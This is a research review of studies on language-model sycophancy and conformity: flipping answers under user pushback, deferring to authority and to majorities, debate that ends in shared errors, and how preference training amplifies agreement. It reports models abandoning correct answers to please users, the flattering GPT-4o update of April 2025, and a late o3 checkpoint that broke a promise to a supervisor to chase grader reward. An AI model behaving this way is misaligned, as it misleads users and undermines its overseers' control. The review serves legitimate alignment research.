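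The rationale helped much less under pressure from the user. When the researchers planted a model's usual verdict and the user stated the opposite opinion, adding a rationale reduced the opinion's effect by only 3.1 points on average. Some models hardly shifted even without a rationale, so there was little to reduce. Among the five that did shift, the reduction was 6.3 points. Text of the same length that claimed careful deliberation but contained no argument gave much of the same protection, so the content of the reasons seems to matter less than their presence.

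Subtracting the control rate can also make a model look more sycophantic when it gives up the answer no more often under pressure. Suppose a model abandons a planted answer 70 per cent of the time under pressure, with or without a rationale, but the rationale lowers the control rate from 42 to 31 per cent. The calculated effect then rises from 28 to 39 points. Huang and Zhang saw this pattern when they planted the less usual verdict. A fair report would give both rates as well as the difference.

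### Arithmetic, where an answer can be wrong

Huang and Zhang gave six of the models arithmetic problems with known answers to find out whether a model that changed its answer was giving in or correcting a mistake. In one problem, x starts at 60 and y at 10. Each round adds y to x if x is even and subtracts it if x is odd, then replaces x with the remainder after dividing by 139. It then raises y by 1, returning it to 6 once it passes 22. The model has to say whether x is larger or smaller than 93.5 after 54 rounds. At that point x is 87, so the correct answer is "smaller".

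The researchers measured how much more often the user's objection made models give up wrong answers than correct ones. They averaged this over problems a model usually got right and problems it usually got wrong, so that a model returning to its usual answer would not be mistaken for one correcting an error. A positive score means the objections mostly removed errors.

Sonnet 4.6 scored +51.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and +65.2 when the user disputed the answer. It evidently treated the objection as a request to check its answer. It wrote out calculations in 15 per cent of its replies when there was no objection, but in 70 to 91 per cent under four of the six polite objections. Under those four, 85 to 94 per cent of the replies with calculations ended with the correct answer, so a high flip rate would be a good sign in this model.

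When the user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, for a score of −16.5 points. When its reply contained no written calculation, it changed its answer 98 per cent of the time. In the problem above, it first answered "smaller", though it had miscalculated x as 93 instead of 87. After the user objected, it said it would recalculate but showed no calculation, gave x as 94 and switched to "larger". But when the user asked "Are you sure?" instead, the model changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 17.5 points.

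A model's behaviour on moral questions poorly predicted its behaviour on arithmetic. GPT-5 mini moved most on the moral scenarios when the user stated an opinion, but barely moved on arithmetic. Haiku 4.5's effect was 13.1 points on the moral scenarios and between 68 and 75 points on arithmetic.

For each model, the researchers chose problems hard enough that it answered them inconsistently, so these figures do not apply to easy sums. They left out Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because those models got nearly everything right. Nine of the eleven models in the wider study ran with reasoning off or at a minimum. A model that can reason before every answer might make fewer initial errors and check objections more often.

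A written calculation did more than a moral rationale to keep a model from abandoning an answer, at least in Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers planted a correct answer with every step shown, pressure made the model abandon it 4 to 6 percentage points more often. When the planted answer gave only the final value and the verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points.

But planted steps could also make the model less likely to correct a mistake. When an error in one round carried through to a wrong answer, the model corrected that answer less often than the same kind of answer without the steps, by 29 percentage points when the user disputed it and 41 when the user asked "Are you sure?". The model still corrected the faulty calculation in 57 per cent of replies to a dispute and 38 per cent of replies to "Are you sure?", while it abandoned the sound calculation in only 6 and 4 per cent. On a new set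 of problems, it was no longer clear that the steps helped this model keep correct answers, but they still made it less likely to correct wrong ones.

### Testing a claim and its opposite

Agreement can also be mistaken for sycophancy when the model simply shares the user's view. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore tests both sides of each topic in separate conversations. For example, the user claims in one that cats are better than dogs, and in the other that dogs are better than cats. Buchan tested 25 topics on one small model, Llama 3 8B, which answered each claim 20 times.

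The model agreed 90 per cent of the time when the user said books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies, so it showed a stable preference for books rather than sycophancy. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides, with an average agreement of 93 per cent.

Buchan measures how often a model agrees with a claim and how often it agrees with the opposite claim, then scores the topic by the lower rate. A model that agrees with one claim 90 per cent of the time and with its opposite 10 per cent scores 10, while a model that agrees with both 93 per cent of the time scores 93. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation, which may have encouraged it to agree, so the method is more useful than these rates.

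Testing models on both true and false factual claims also catches the opposite fault, rejecting everything a user says. A model with this fault would pass a test made up only of false statements such as "The Earth is flat", but would fail when a user said that the Earth is round. Llama 3 8B responded sensibly to factual claims, agreeing with false ones less than 6 per cent of the time and with true ones 55 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the topic.

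The pressure test in the UNESCO study, like Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

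## Is a model moved by the argument, its source or the number of voices?

When somebody disputes a model's answer, the message may contain a different answer, a reason for it and some sign of who is speaking. In a group, several speakers may also say the same thing. Most tests of pushback vary these influences together, so the flip rate (how often models change their answers) cannot show which one caused the change. Several studies from 2026 vary them separately. Models usually respond more to reasons than to bare claims, but they differ greatly in how much they respond to either.

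### The same advice in three places

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on four-option exam questions. Ni asked the model each question seven times and picked 300 that it answered correctly every time. In the experiment itself, the model got only 0.9 per cent of these wrong without advice.

Each test then added one paragraph of advice in favour of the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. The paragraph named a speaker, such as "the session organiser", and gave the answer with or without a hedge. In some tests it then gave a persuasive but false argument written by Claude Opus 5.5. Ni put this paragraph at the end of the system message (the developer's instructions), at the top of the user's message before the question, or after the answer options.

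| Position of the advice | Error after a bare claim | Error after a claim with a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system message | 11% | 62% |
| Top of the user's message | 14% | 67% |
| After the options | 22% | 40% |

A bare claim did the most harm when it was placed just before the model's reply, where the error rate reached 21.7 per cent. A claim with an argument did the most harm when it was placed before the question. The end of the system message and the start of the user's message are next to each other in the text, so any difference between them comes from the system or user label. That difference was only 3 to 6 points, and the advice did slightly less harm in the system message, although developers' instructions are supposed to carry more weight.

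Ni repeated the test with an independently written prompt. The false argument again did far more harm before the question than after the options (61.5 against 37.4 per cent). But the results for the bare claim differed by only 2.5 points across the three positions, so the finding about arguments is more dependable than the one about bare claims.

Ni did not test why the argument's position in the prompt matters. Perhaps a model that reads the argument first uses it to interpret the question and options, while a model that reads them first is already leaning towards an answer when it gets to the argument.

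### Who signs the advice

The speaker and the tone also had large effects. When the advice came from the session organiser or a named professor instead of "another participant", error rose by about 10 points for a bare claim and about 25 for a claim with an argument. The organiser and the professor had nearly the same effect. Stating the advice flatly instead of hedging it added 16 points for a bare claim and 27 for a claim with an argument. When a bare claim came after the options, error was 6.6 per cent if a participant hedged it and 49.9 per cent if the organiser stated it flatly. Error reached 90.0 per cent when the organiser's advice included the false argument and came before the question.

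Other experiments find smaller effects. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), an anonymous source and an expert gave the same two-sentence argument. Compared with a neutral description of similar length, the expert label raised reversals by 3.0 points in GPT-4o-mini and 3.6 in GPT-5.6-terra. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that influence rose steadily with the endorser's stated expertise, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. It also reports that reasoning models were about as susceptible as others.

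All of Ni's figures come from one model, one benchmark and one family of notes, and the model is unusually deferential. Ni cites *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A model like Gemini might make almost no such errors for position or tone to affect.

### Showing the model a worked answer

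Ni also tested whether earlier reasoning makes a model less likely to change its answer, using 100 questions that the model had answered correctly in only three to five of the seven attempts. The model answered each question, and Ni then showed it a sentence such as "Another participant says the answer is B", with or without an argument. In some versions, the prompt also included the model's recorded working and answer, labelled either as its previous reply or as another participant's solution.

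| What the model saw before the advice | Correct answers lost: bare wrong claim | Correct answers lost: wrong claim with argument | Wrong answers fixed: bare correct claim | Wrong answers fixed: correct claim with argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 27.6% | 40.2% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Its working, labelled as its own | 1.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| Its working, labelled as another's | 1.0% | 16.1% | 44.8% | 80.0% |

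The worked answer helped the model keep correct answers about equally well under either label, but it also made the model keep more of its mistakes. A bare correct claim led the model to correct 80 per cent of its wrong answers when it saw no earlier working, but only 23 per cent when it saw its own. Part of that drop is unrelated to the advice, because a model that can see its working also corrects itself less often when nobody objects (8.5 against 21.4 per cent). After Ni subtracted those rates, seeing the working still reduced corrections by 40 percentage points, though the estimate is rough, with a likely range of 15 to 64.

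Even when the model could see its own wrong working, it accepted a correct claim three times as often if the claim came with reasons. Seeing an earlier answer also makes an agent less likely to give in to a group. Ni cites *Silent Dissent* (2026), which found that hiding an agent's own earlier answer nearly doubled how often it gave in to a wrong majority.

Ni's finding that the label makes little difference seems to conflict with *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026). Batra and colleagues gave a model two conflicting replies, one labelled as its own and one as another agent's, then swapped the labels without changing the text. In three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, the "own" label multiplied the odds of a reply's answer over its rival by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the reply within the prompt had almost no effect. The two results may be compatible, because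 the studies used different designs. Batra and colleagues made two worked replies compete and measured probabilities, while Ni showed one worked reply and counted final answers, and could not rule out a difference of about five points.

### Reasons, track records and titles

Batra and colleagues also split the messages that agents sent each other into reasoning and final answer, and tested each part alone. Seeing only another agent's final answer multiplied the odds that Qwen3.5-9B would give that answer by 1.8, and seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by 3.7. The second figure somewhat overstates the effect of reasoning, because the researchers removed only the line with the final answer, and the remaining text often reveals it.

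They then described the other agent as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Replacing a poor record with a strong one multiplied the odds by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 in the three models. Replacing the member of the public with the professor multiplied them by 1.08, 1.01 and 2.2. All three models sensibly gave a professor with a poor record less weight than an agent with no description.

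Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied source and evidence together. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale of agreement. Each then read a counter-claim it had written itself, which the prompt attributed to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO). The source cited one of four levels of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated trial of 8,200. Qi and Lerman scored the result as

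trust elasticity = shift towards the counter-claim / (source level × evidence level)

with both levels running from 1 to 4. On clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA, the models averaged between 0.02 and 0.26, which Qi and Lerman call immunity.

The division makes the models look more resistant than they were. A two-point shift scores 2 when the Reddit user cites the pilot study, but only 0.125 when the WHO cites the trial. According to the paper's own appendix, all four models moved 1 to 2 points on the false claims when the source was the WHO. The score can also conceal a model that ignores both source and evidence. Grok-3 averaged 0.54 on a claim about ketogenic diets, which is what a two-point shift under all 16 combinations would give. (The appendix also describes a "backfire" that the main text does not find. It seems to count falling agreement as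 backfire even for claims the model had accepted at first, where it means that the model was persuaded.)

A simpler measure in the same study, which avoids the division, is how often a professor or the WHO moved a model further than a Reddit user or a dietitian did with the same weak evidence. Averaged over the 12 claims, this happened in 75 per cent of comparisons for GPT-4o and 34 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama was also the most persuadable of the four models, so its low figure is not a sign of independence and may mean that it moved whatever the source.

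### Second thoughts, peers' answers and peers' reasons

Hao and colleagues designed a test to separate the effect of reconsidering an answer from the influence of peers. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam questions and studied the 5,200 individual answers to questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy answered these questions again under three conditions, starting each time from its first answer. It reflected alone, saw the other copies' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning. The table groups the changed answers by the least information needed to change them.

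| What changed the answer | Answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting alone | 1,923 (37.0%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 960 (18.5%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reading their reasons as well | 487 (9.4%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |

A further 1,687 answers never changed, and 143 fitted none of these patterns. Only the 960 in the middle row, or 29.3 per cent of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same after reflection, meet the researchers' strict definition of conformity. Even this share may be too high, because a copy had to repeat its answer only once to count as stable, and a copy without a stable answer will sometimes do that by chance.

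Reading one another's reasoning led the copies to change slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Among copies that started wrong and stayed wrong on reflection, 49.2 per cent had no peer with the correct answer. The final vote was right on 77.35 per cent of all questions whether the copies exchanged reasoning or reflected alone, but the exchange used 57 per cent more tokens.

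Hao and colleagues tested what kind of message persuades models by giving them a single peer with a wrong answer, using 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to give in. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4 per cent of the time when the peer only stated it, 78.2 per cent when the peer added generic text that looked like reasoning but solved nothing, and 87.0 per cent when the peer gave a plausible wrong argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the figures were 20.0, 11.8 and 37.2 per cent. The generic text thus made GPT-4o more likely to agree and DeepSeek less likely. The plausible argument was the most persuasive message for both models, and also for Qwen3-Plus.

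### Counting heads

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, across 23 models, conformity rose with the number of peers who gave a wrong answer but not with how emphatically they stated it. When one peer gave the correct answer against a wrong majority, conformity fell by 7.5 points on the MMLU exam questions and by 16.0 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The reduction came from what the dissenter said rather than from the break in unanimity.

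Small models may respond to little more than the number of voices on each side. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave each model seven peers and varied how many were allies who opposed the wrong answer. Models with at most 4 billion parameters conformed to the wrong answer 27.8 per cent of the time without an ally and 29.2 per cent with one. The rate fell to 15.2 per cent with three allies and 3.5 per cent with four, which put the wrong answer in the minority. Models with 27 billion parameters or more conformed 7.1 per cent of the time without an ally, and each added ally lowered that rate.

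*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten other participants giving a wrong answer were often no more influential than five. The content of the wrong answer mattered more than the number of participants. Answers close to the model's own swayed it immediately, while distant ones had a negligible effect.

### Debates that end in shared mistakes

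These effects can accumulate when agents talk for several rounds, even if nobody has assigned them a side. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of the same small model through three rounds. On mathematics problems with large numbers, teams of Qwen2.5-7B improved every round and reached 58.8 per cent accuracy. But copies that revised their work alone reached 61.0 per cent, and copies that read reasoning about unrelated problems reached 63.2 per cent, so the improvement evidently came from having another try.

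With Ministral 3 8B, accuracy on the same problems went from 27.7 to 18.3 and then 20.7 per cent, while copies working alone reached 48.3 per cent. Some of the fall may come from unfinished answers rather than from debate, because the researchers limited each reply to 350 tokens. On exam questions, that limit had cut off so many of Ministral's replies that they raised it to 1,024, but they did not raise it for the mathematics.

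The exam questions give clearer evidence of conformity. After the last round, Qwen's copies gave the previous round's most popular answer 85.5 per cent of the time, though this includes cases where that answer was correct. On the mathematics problems, seeing two peers led to this nearly as often as seeing nine (69.4 against 73.4 per cent).

Mixing different models does not reliably prevent debate from lowering accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of three agents on three benchmarks, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark, the majority answer was less accurate after two rounds of debate than before it. The largest loss was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent. On the same benchmark, however, the accuracy of a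 group with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent.

Agents in this study were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. That suggests conformity, but these agents may also have been unsure of their answers, since a model is most likely to be alone with the right answer on a hard question. The study had no condition in which agents reconsidered alone, so it cannot separate conformity from uncertainty. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce these changes.

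Debate did much better on logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had agents work out which characters always lie, which always tell the truth and which may do either. The share solved rose from 17 to 69 per cent for puzzles with four characters and from 3 to 36 per cent for those with eight. Again, the study did not compare debate with agents working alone, so part of the gain may come from going through the puzzle one character at a time.

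Majorities strongly influenced agents even on logic puzzles. Agents that faced a wrong majority reached the correct answer in only 3.6 to 34.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Agents that followed arguments a separate model had rated as sound were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Debate may have helped more on these puzzles than on common-sense questions because agents can check an argument against a puzzle's clues.

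Debate can also make agreement less informative. Batra and colleagues compared three debating agents with three that reflected alone for the same number of rounds. Debate raised accuracy over the agents' first vote by about one percentage point at most, but it increased the share of questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with reflection. They converted the agents' agreement into a number of independent voters:

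effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. There are three effective voters when ρ is 0, meaning one agent's errors are unrelated to another's, and only one when ρ is 1, meaning they always succeed and fail together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, so a user who then saw all three agree would have little more than one opinion to go on. Reflection left 1.70 to 2.10.

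### When should a model follow others?

Changing an answer because others disagree can be rational. Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks the correct one 70 per cent of the time and each wrong one 10 per cent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, a model that learns the source chose B should multiply its odds of B against A by 7.

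A model that gives A a 95 per cent chance and divides the rest equally among the other options favours A over B by 57 to 1. After hearing the source choose B, it should still favour A by about 8 to 1. A model that gives A only a 50 per cent chance starts at 3 to 1 in favour of A, and should switch to B. Three independent sources that all choose B multiply the odds of B over A by 343, which is enough to overturn even the 95 per cent belief, but three copies that always agree multiply them by only 7, as a single source does.

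So responding to expertise, or to how many people hold a view, is not in itself a fault in a model. A session organiser may well have the answer key. Even Qi and Lerman's models might have been right to change position when told that the WHO had a large, replicated trial, since they could not have detected that the researchers had invented it.

A test can expose deference that evidence cannot justify by changing something irrelevant while keeping the information the same. Ni's position test put the same false argument before or after the question, and it produced 67 per cent error in one position and 40 per cent in the other. Another test is to work out how reliable a source would have to be to justify the deference. If the model's 0.9 per cent error rate on Ni's easier questions is a fair measure of its uncertainty, a bare claim should change its answer only if the source is right more than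 about 97 per cent of the time. An organiser might be that reliable, but "another participant" hardly would be, and a bare claim from one after the options still produced 17.8 per cent error.

Researchers can also vary factors that should affect a model's answer and check whether the answer changes. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) varies the sources' verified histories, the completeness of the evidence, and whether several reports rest on separate records or share one. A model that gives five reports of one record the same weight as five separate records is responding to the number of voices. The models in Batra and colleagues' study passed a test of this kind when they trusted a source's track record over its title.

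*BASIL* compares a model's shifts with the shifts Bayes' rule prescribes, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how closely a model's expressed confidence in a fixed claim follows the user's apparent stance. This shows how much the model defers to the user, but not whether the user gave it a reason to.

The distinction matters when trying to make models firmer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that sycophancy and useful updating rely on partly overlapping components inside a model, so suppressing one may weaken the other. Hao and colleagues found the same trade-off in behaviour when they gave a prompt encouraging independence to the copies of GPT-4o most likely to follow their peers. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones fell by 2.1, while accuracy did not detectably improve.

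## Are giving in and holding an assigned side one tendency or two?

If one tendency makes a model both give in to users and defend assigned sides, training that weakens one behaviour should weaken the other. A model that never gave in to users might then make a poor devil's advocate. If the two behaviours have separate causes, developers could reduce sycophancy without making the model worse at defending an assigned side.

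The argument for a single tendency is that both behaviours are deference. In each, the model writes text to support a conclusion that someone else supplied, whether a developer giving an order or a user who keeps insisting. When a user objects, an advocate holds its position and a sycophant drops it, but the difference may lie only in whom the model is deferring to. The debaters that chose whichever side the judge seemed likely to favour deferred both to the judge and to their instructions, since they had been told to win.

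The argument for two tendencies starts with the different purposes of the replies. Someone who requests the best case that Sydney is Australia's capital knows that the reply is an exercise, and can still ask what the capital really is. Someone who asks sincerely, and hears "Sydney" only because they hinted at it, doesn't know that the model's own answer was different. The faults also differ, since an advocate can fail to drop a conclusion that the evidence contradicts, while a sycophant gives in to the user.

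Openness explains why holding an assigned side is acceptable and giving in isn't, but a single habit of compliance could still cause both. Studying training is a better way to find the cause, because it can show whether the two behaviours change together.

### How preference training can reward agreement

Training on human preferences can teach a model to agree with users if people prefer replies that agree with them. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues checked whether people do, using 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. From these labels, a statistical model correctly predicted which reply people had chosen in 71.3 per cent of pairs it had not seen. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance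 of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

The same study tested the preference model used to train Claude 2, which scored replies by how much people would like them. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also chose the agreeing reply more often as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so the agreeing replies had probably convinced them rather than flattered them.

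Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a biased reward makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training.) In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a user with a false belief, their result amounts to

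odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m₁ / m₀

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over replies that agree and m₀ is its average over replies that correct the user.

Suppose a model agrees 20 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and m₁ / m₀ is 2.7. Training raises the odds to about 0.68, so the model then agrees about 40 per cent of the time. A model that started at 1 per cent would end below 3 per cent. This kind of training amplifies an existing tendency, and it has little effect on a model that almost always gives the same answer.

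Training can increase agreement even when corrections receive a higher average reward. Suppose every correction receives a reward of 1, while one in ten agreeing replies receives 5 and the rest receive 0, for an average of 0.5. With gentle training (β = 0.1), agreement falls slightly from its starting rate of 20 per cent to 19 per cent. With stronger training (β = 1), it rises to 59 per cent, because the few agreeing replies with high rewards are given much more weight. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this bias predicted which way a model's behaviour moved.

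Results from 2023 were mixed, which the formula allows. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. But this kind of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of feedback training gone wrong is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that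 took about a day.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Automated test results had looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

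This fits the account of preference training, though OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and changed several things at once. OpenAI did not say in either statement whether the update also made GPT-4o more obedient when told to defend a side, so the episode is not enough to choose between the two views. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave the model a new instruction that reduced its deference to users. This could only work because the model also follows its developer, which suggests that the two kinds of deference can work against each other.

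### Deference and commitment during training

Huang and Cai (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on when yielding appears, in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) from 30 lines of open models. Each test began with a short moral account, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They then inserted a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had already given it. The user stated an opinion, challenged the verdict without offering another, or made a neutral remark, and the model had to give its verdict again.

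With invented numbers, the table shows how often a model might answer "wrong" the second time.

| Planted verdict | User says "wrong" | User says "acceptable" | Neutral remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Acceptable | 65% | 5% | 20% |

Deference is how much the user's opinion shifts the model's answers. Averaged over the two planted verdicts, the model answers "wrong" 80 per cent of the time when the user says "wrong" and 20 per cent when the user says "acceptable". Deference is half that difference, or 30 points. Commitment is how much the planted verdict shifts the answers, measured the same way. It is 30 points after a neutral remark (half the difference between 80 and 20) but only 15 when the user states an opinion (half the difference between 65 and 35).

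An opposing opinion makes this model abandon the planted verdict 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent after a neutral remark. The extra 45 points are the sum of 30 points of deference and 15 points of lost commitment, and this sum holds for any set of numbers:

extra flips = deference + (commitment without an opinion − commitment with one)

A flip rate therefore combines two quantities that training might change separately.

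In OLMo-3 7B, yielding and commitment rose at about the same time, well before any preference training. They rose when its developers added text containing instructions to the later part of pretraining. Within 2,000 training steps, deference rose from 21 to 43 points and extra flips from 24 to 59. Commitment after a neutral remark rose from 4 to 28 points by step 4,000. The timing of yielding differed between models. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint, while Apertus v1 8B yielded little until its developers trained it on example replies. In most model lines, yielding came before that stage, and later training raised or lowered it by a median of 11 points.

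Preference training therefore did not create the habit in most of these models, which agrees with Shapira and colleagues' formula. Deference and commitment could appear together without being a single tendency, because a model that is only learning to follow a conversation would start paying attention to both speakers at once, for reasons unrelated to serving anyone.

Later training affected the two tendencies differently. OLMo-3 7B has two main released versions, Instruct and Think, made from the same base. Their deference was similar, at 37 and 41 points, but their commitment had moved in opposite directions. When the user only asked for a final answer, the Instruct version tended to move away from the planted verdict (−10 and −18 points for the two verdicts), while the Think version tended to keep it (+19 and +28). Once a user stated an opinion, though, the planted verdict had almost no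 effect on the Think version's answer. The Think version looks more sycophantic when measured by extra flips, partly because it was more committed to the planted verdict before the user gave an opinion.

This is the strongest evidence that holding a position and deferring to a user can change independently. It does not test assigned stances, because nobody told these models to defend the planted verdict. Commitment here means a model's tendency to stick with what appears to be its own earlier answer, and an explicit instruction might strengthen or override that tendency. The two versions also differ in their data and training methods, so Huang and Cai cannot say which of these caused the difference.

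Giving in may itself be more than one tendency. In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a flip from 12 to 94 per cent in Hermes-3 but only from 49 to 60 per cent in Meta's own version, although both models were trained from the same Llama 3.1 8B base. In OLMo-3 7B, the questions on which a stated opinion was most effective at causing flips overlapped only moderately with those on which a bare challenge was. After allowing for flips that happened without pressure, the correlation between the two effects was between 0.30 and 0.42 in the base and the later stages of both versions.

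### Learning to please the grader

A model can also defer to whatever scores its work, which during much of its training is an automatic grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model does what it believes the grader rewards when users or developers want something else. The study was a joint project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

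They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first copy's set, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In the second copy's set, the preferences were reversed. The score is the percentage of the time the first copy used double quotation marks minus the percentage for the second copy. A model that always follows the grader scores 100, one that always follows the leadership scores −100, and one that ignores both parties scores 0. The opposite preferences matter because a model might otherwise follow the grader on the assumption that everyone else wants the same thing.

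The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and a fictional EU law, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed for its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

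Training strengthened the model's deference towards one party and left it much the same towards the rest. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. But if this holds more widely, deference is not a general willingness to serve whoever sets the goal. A separate check supports this interpretation. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks when the user and grader disagreed.

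The result also suggests a better version of the one-tendency view, in which a model that seeks reward would learn to agree with users where their ratings decide the reward, and to stick to an assigned side where a grader checks whether it followed instructions. If so, both behaviours should change when the model's beliefs about what earns reward change. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this, but they measured coding style and honesty rather than these two behaviours.

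### Training a model to doubt itself

A model may sometimes change its answer for reasons that have little to do with serving anyone. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One set of reactions reflected a single belief about the self, such as being incapable, and another set reflected the opposite belief in response to the same events. The researchers then compared the two models on unrelated tasks, including one that measured how likely they were to change an answer after pushback. The table shows how many percentage points more likely the model with the negative belief was to change its answer.

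| Beliefs compared | Llama 3.1 8B, three runs | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless and worthy | 19.3 to 22.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Unlovable and lovable | 26.7 to 36.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Incapable and capable | 11.3 to 47.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Although the training contained no factual disputes, it made a large difference in Llama. It made almost no difference in Qwen and Gemma, but it did affect them in other ways. In all three models, when told that a solution was wrong, the "incapable" version was 9 to 14 points more likely than the "capable" version to give up instead of trying again. A difference near zero can also occur when a model almost always or almost never changes its answer, so the table does not prove that Qwen and Gemma were firm.

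The training had no reliable effect on how far any of the models favoured a wrong answer the user had suggested. In Llama, then, it changed one kind of giving in without reliably changing another. Self-doubt could explain this, since a model that expects to be wrong has a reason to drop its answer but no particular reason to adopt the user's. But all three negative beliefs raised Llama's flip rate, and Wu and colleagues had not predicted which would raise it most, so a generally negative tone might be enough to raise it. They did not test whether the self-doubting models also argued assigned sides less firmly.

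### Testing one model on both behaviours

None of these studies separately measured how the same model defends an assigned side and how readily it gives in to users on its own answers. Hong, Byun and colleagues came close by testing the same 17 models on assigned debates and on questions with false assumptions. Two of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, did badly on both, and most of the larger ones did better on both. But the pressure came from a user in both tests, so holding an assigned side also meant resisting the user. More capable models also tend to follow instructions better and know more answers, which could produce the same pattern without any shared tendency.

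Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment separates the two behaviours better. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.1 was the most willing to argue an assigned side and one of the hardest to sway, while Llama 3.1 8B was the least willing and the easiest to sway. This counts against explaining both behaviours as simple obedience, since the most willing advocate should then also have been the easiest to sway. However, seven models are too few to settle the matter, and refusing to write a false argument may reflect safety training more than independence.

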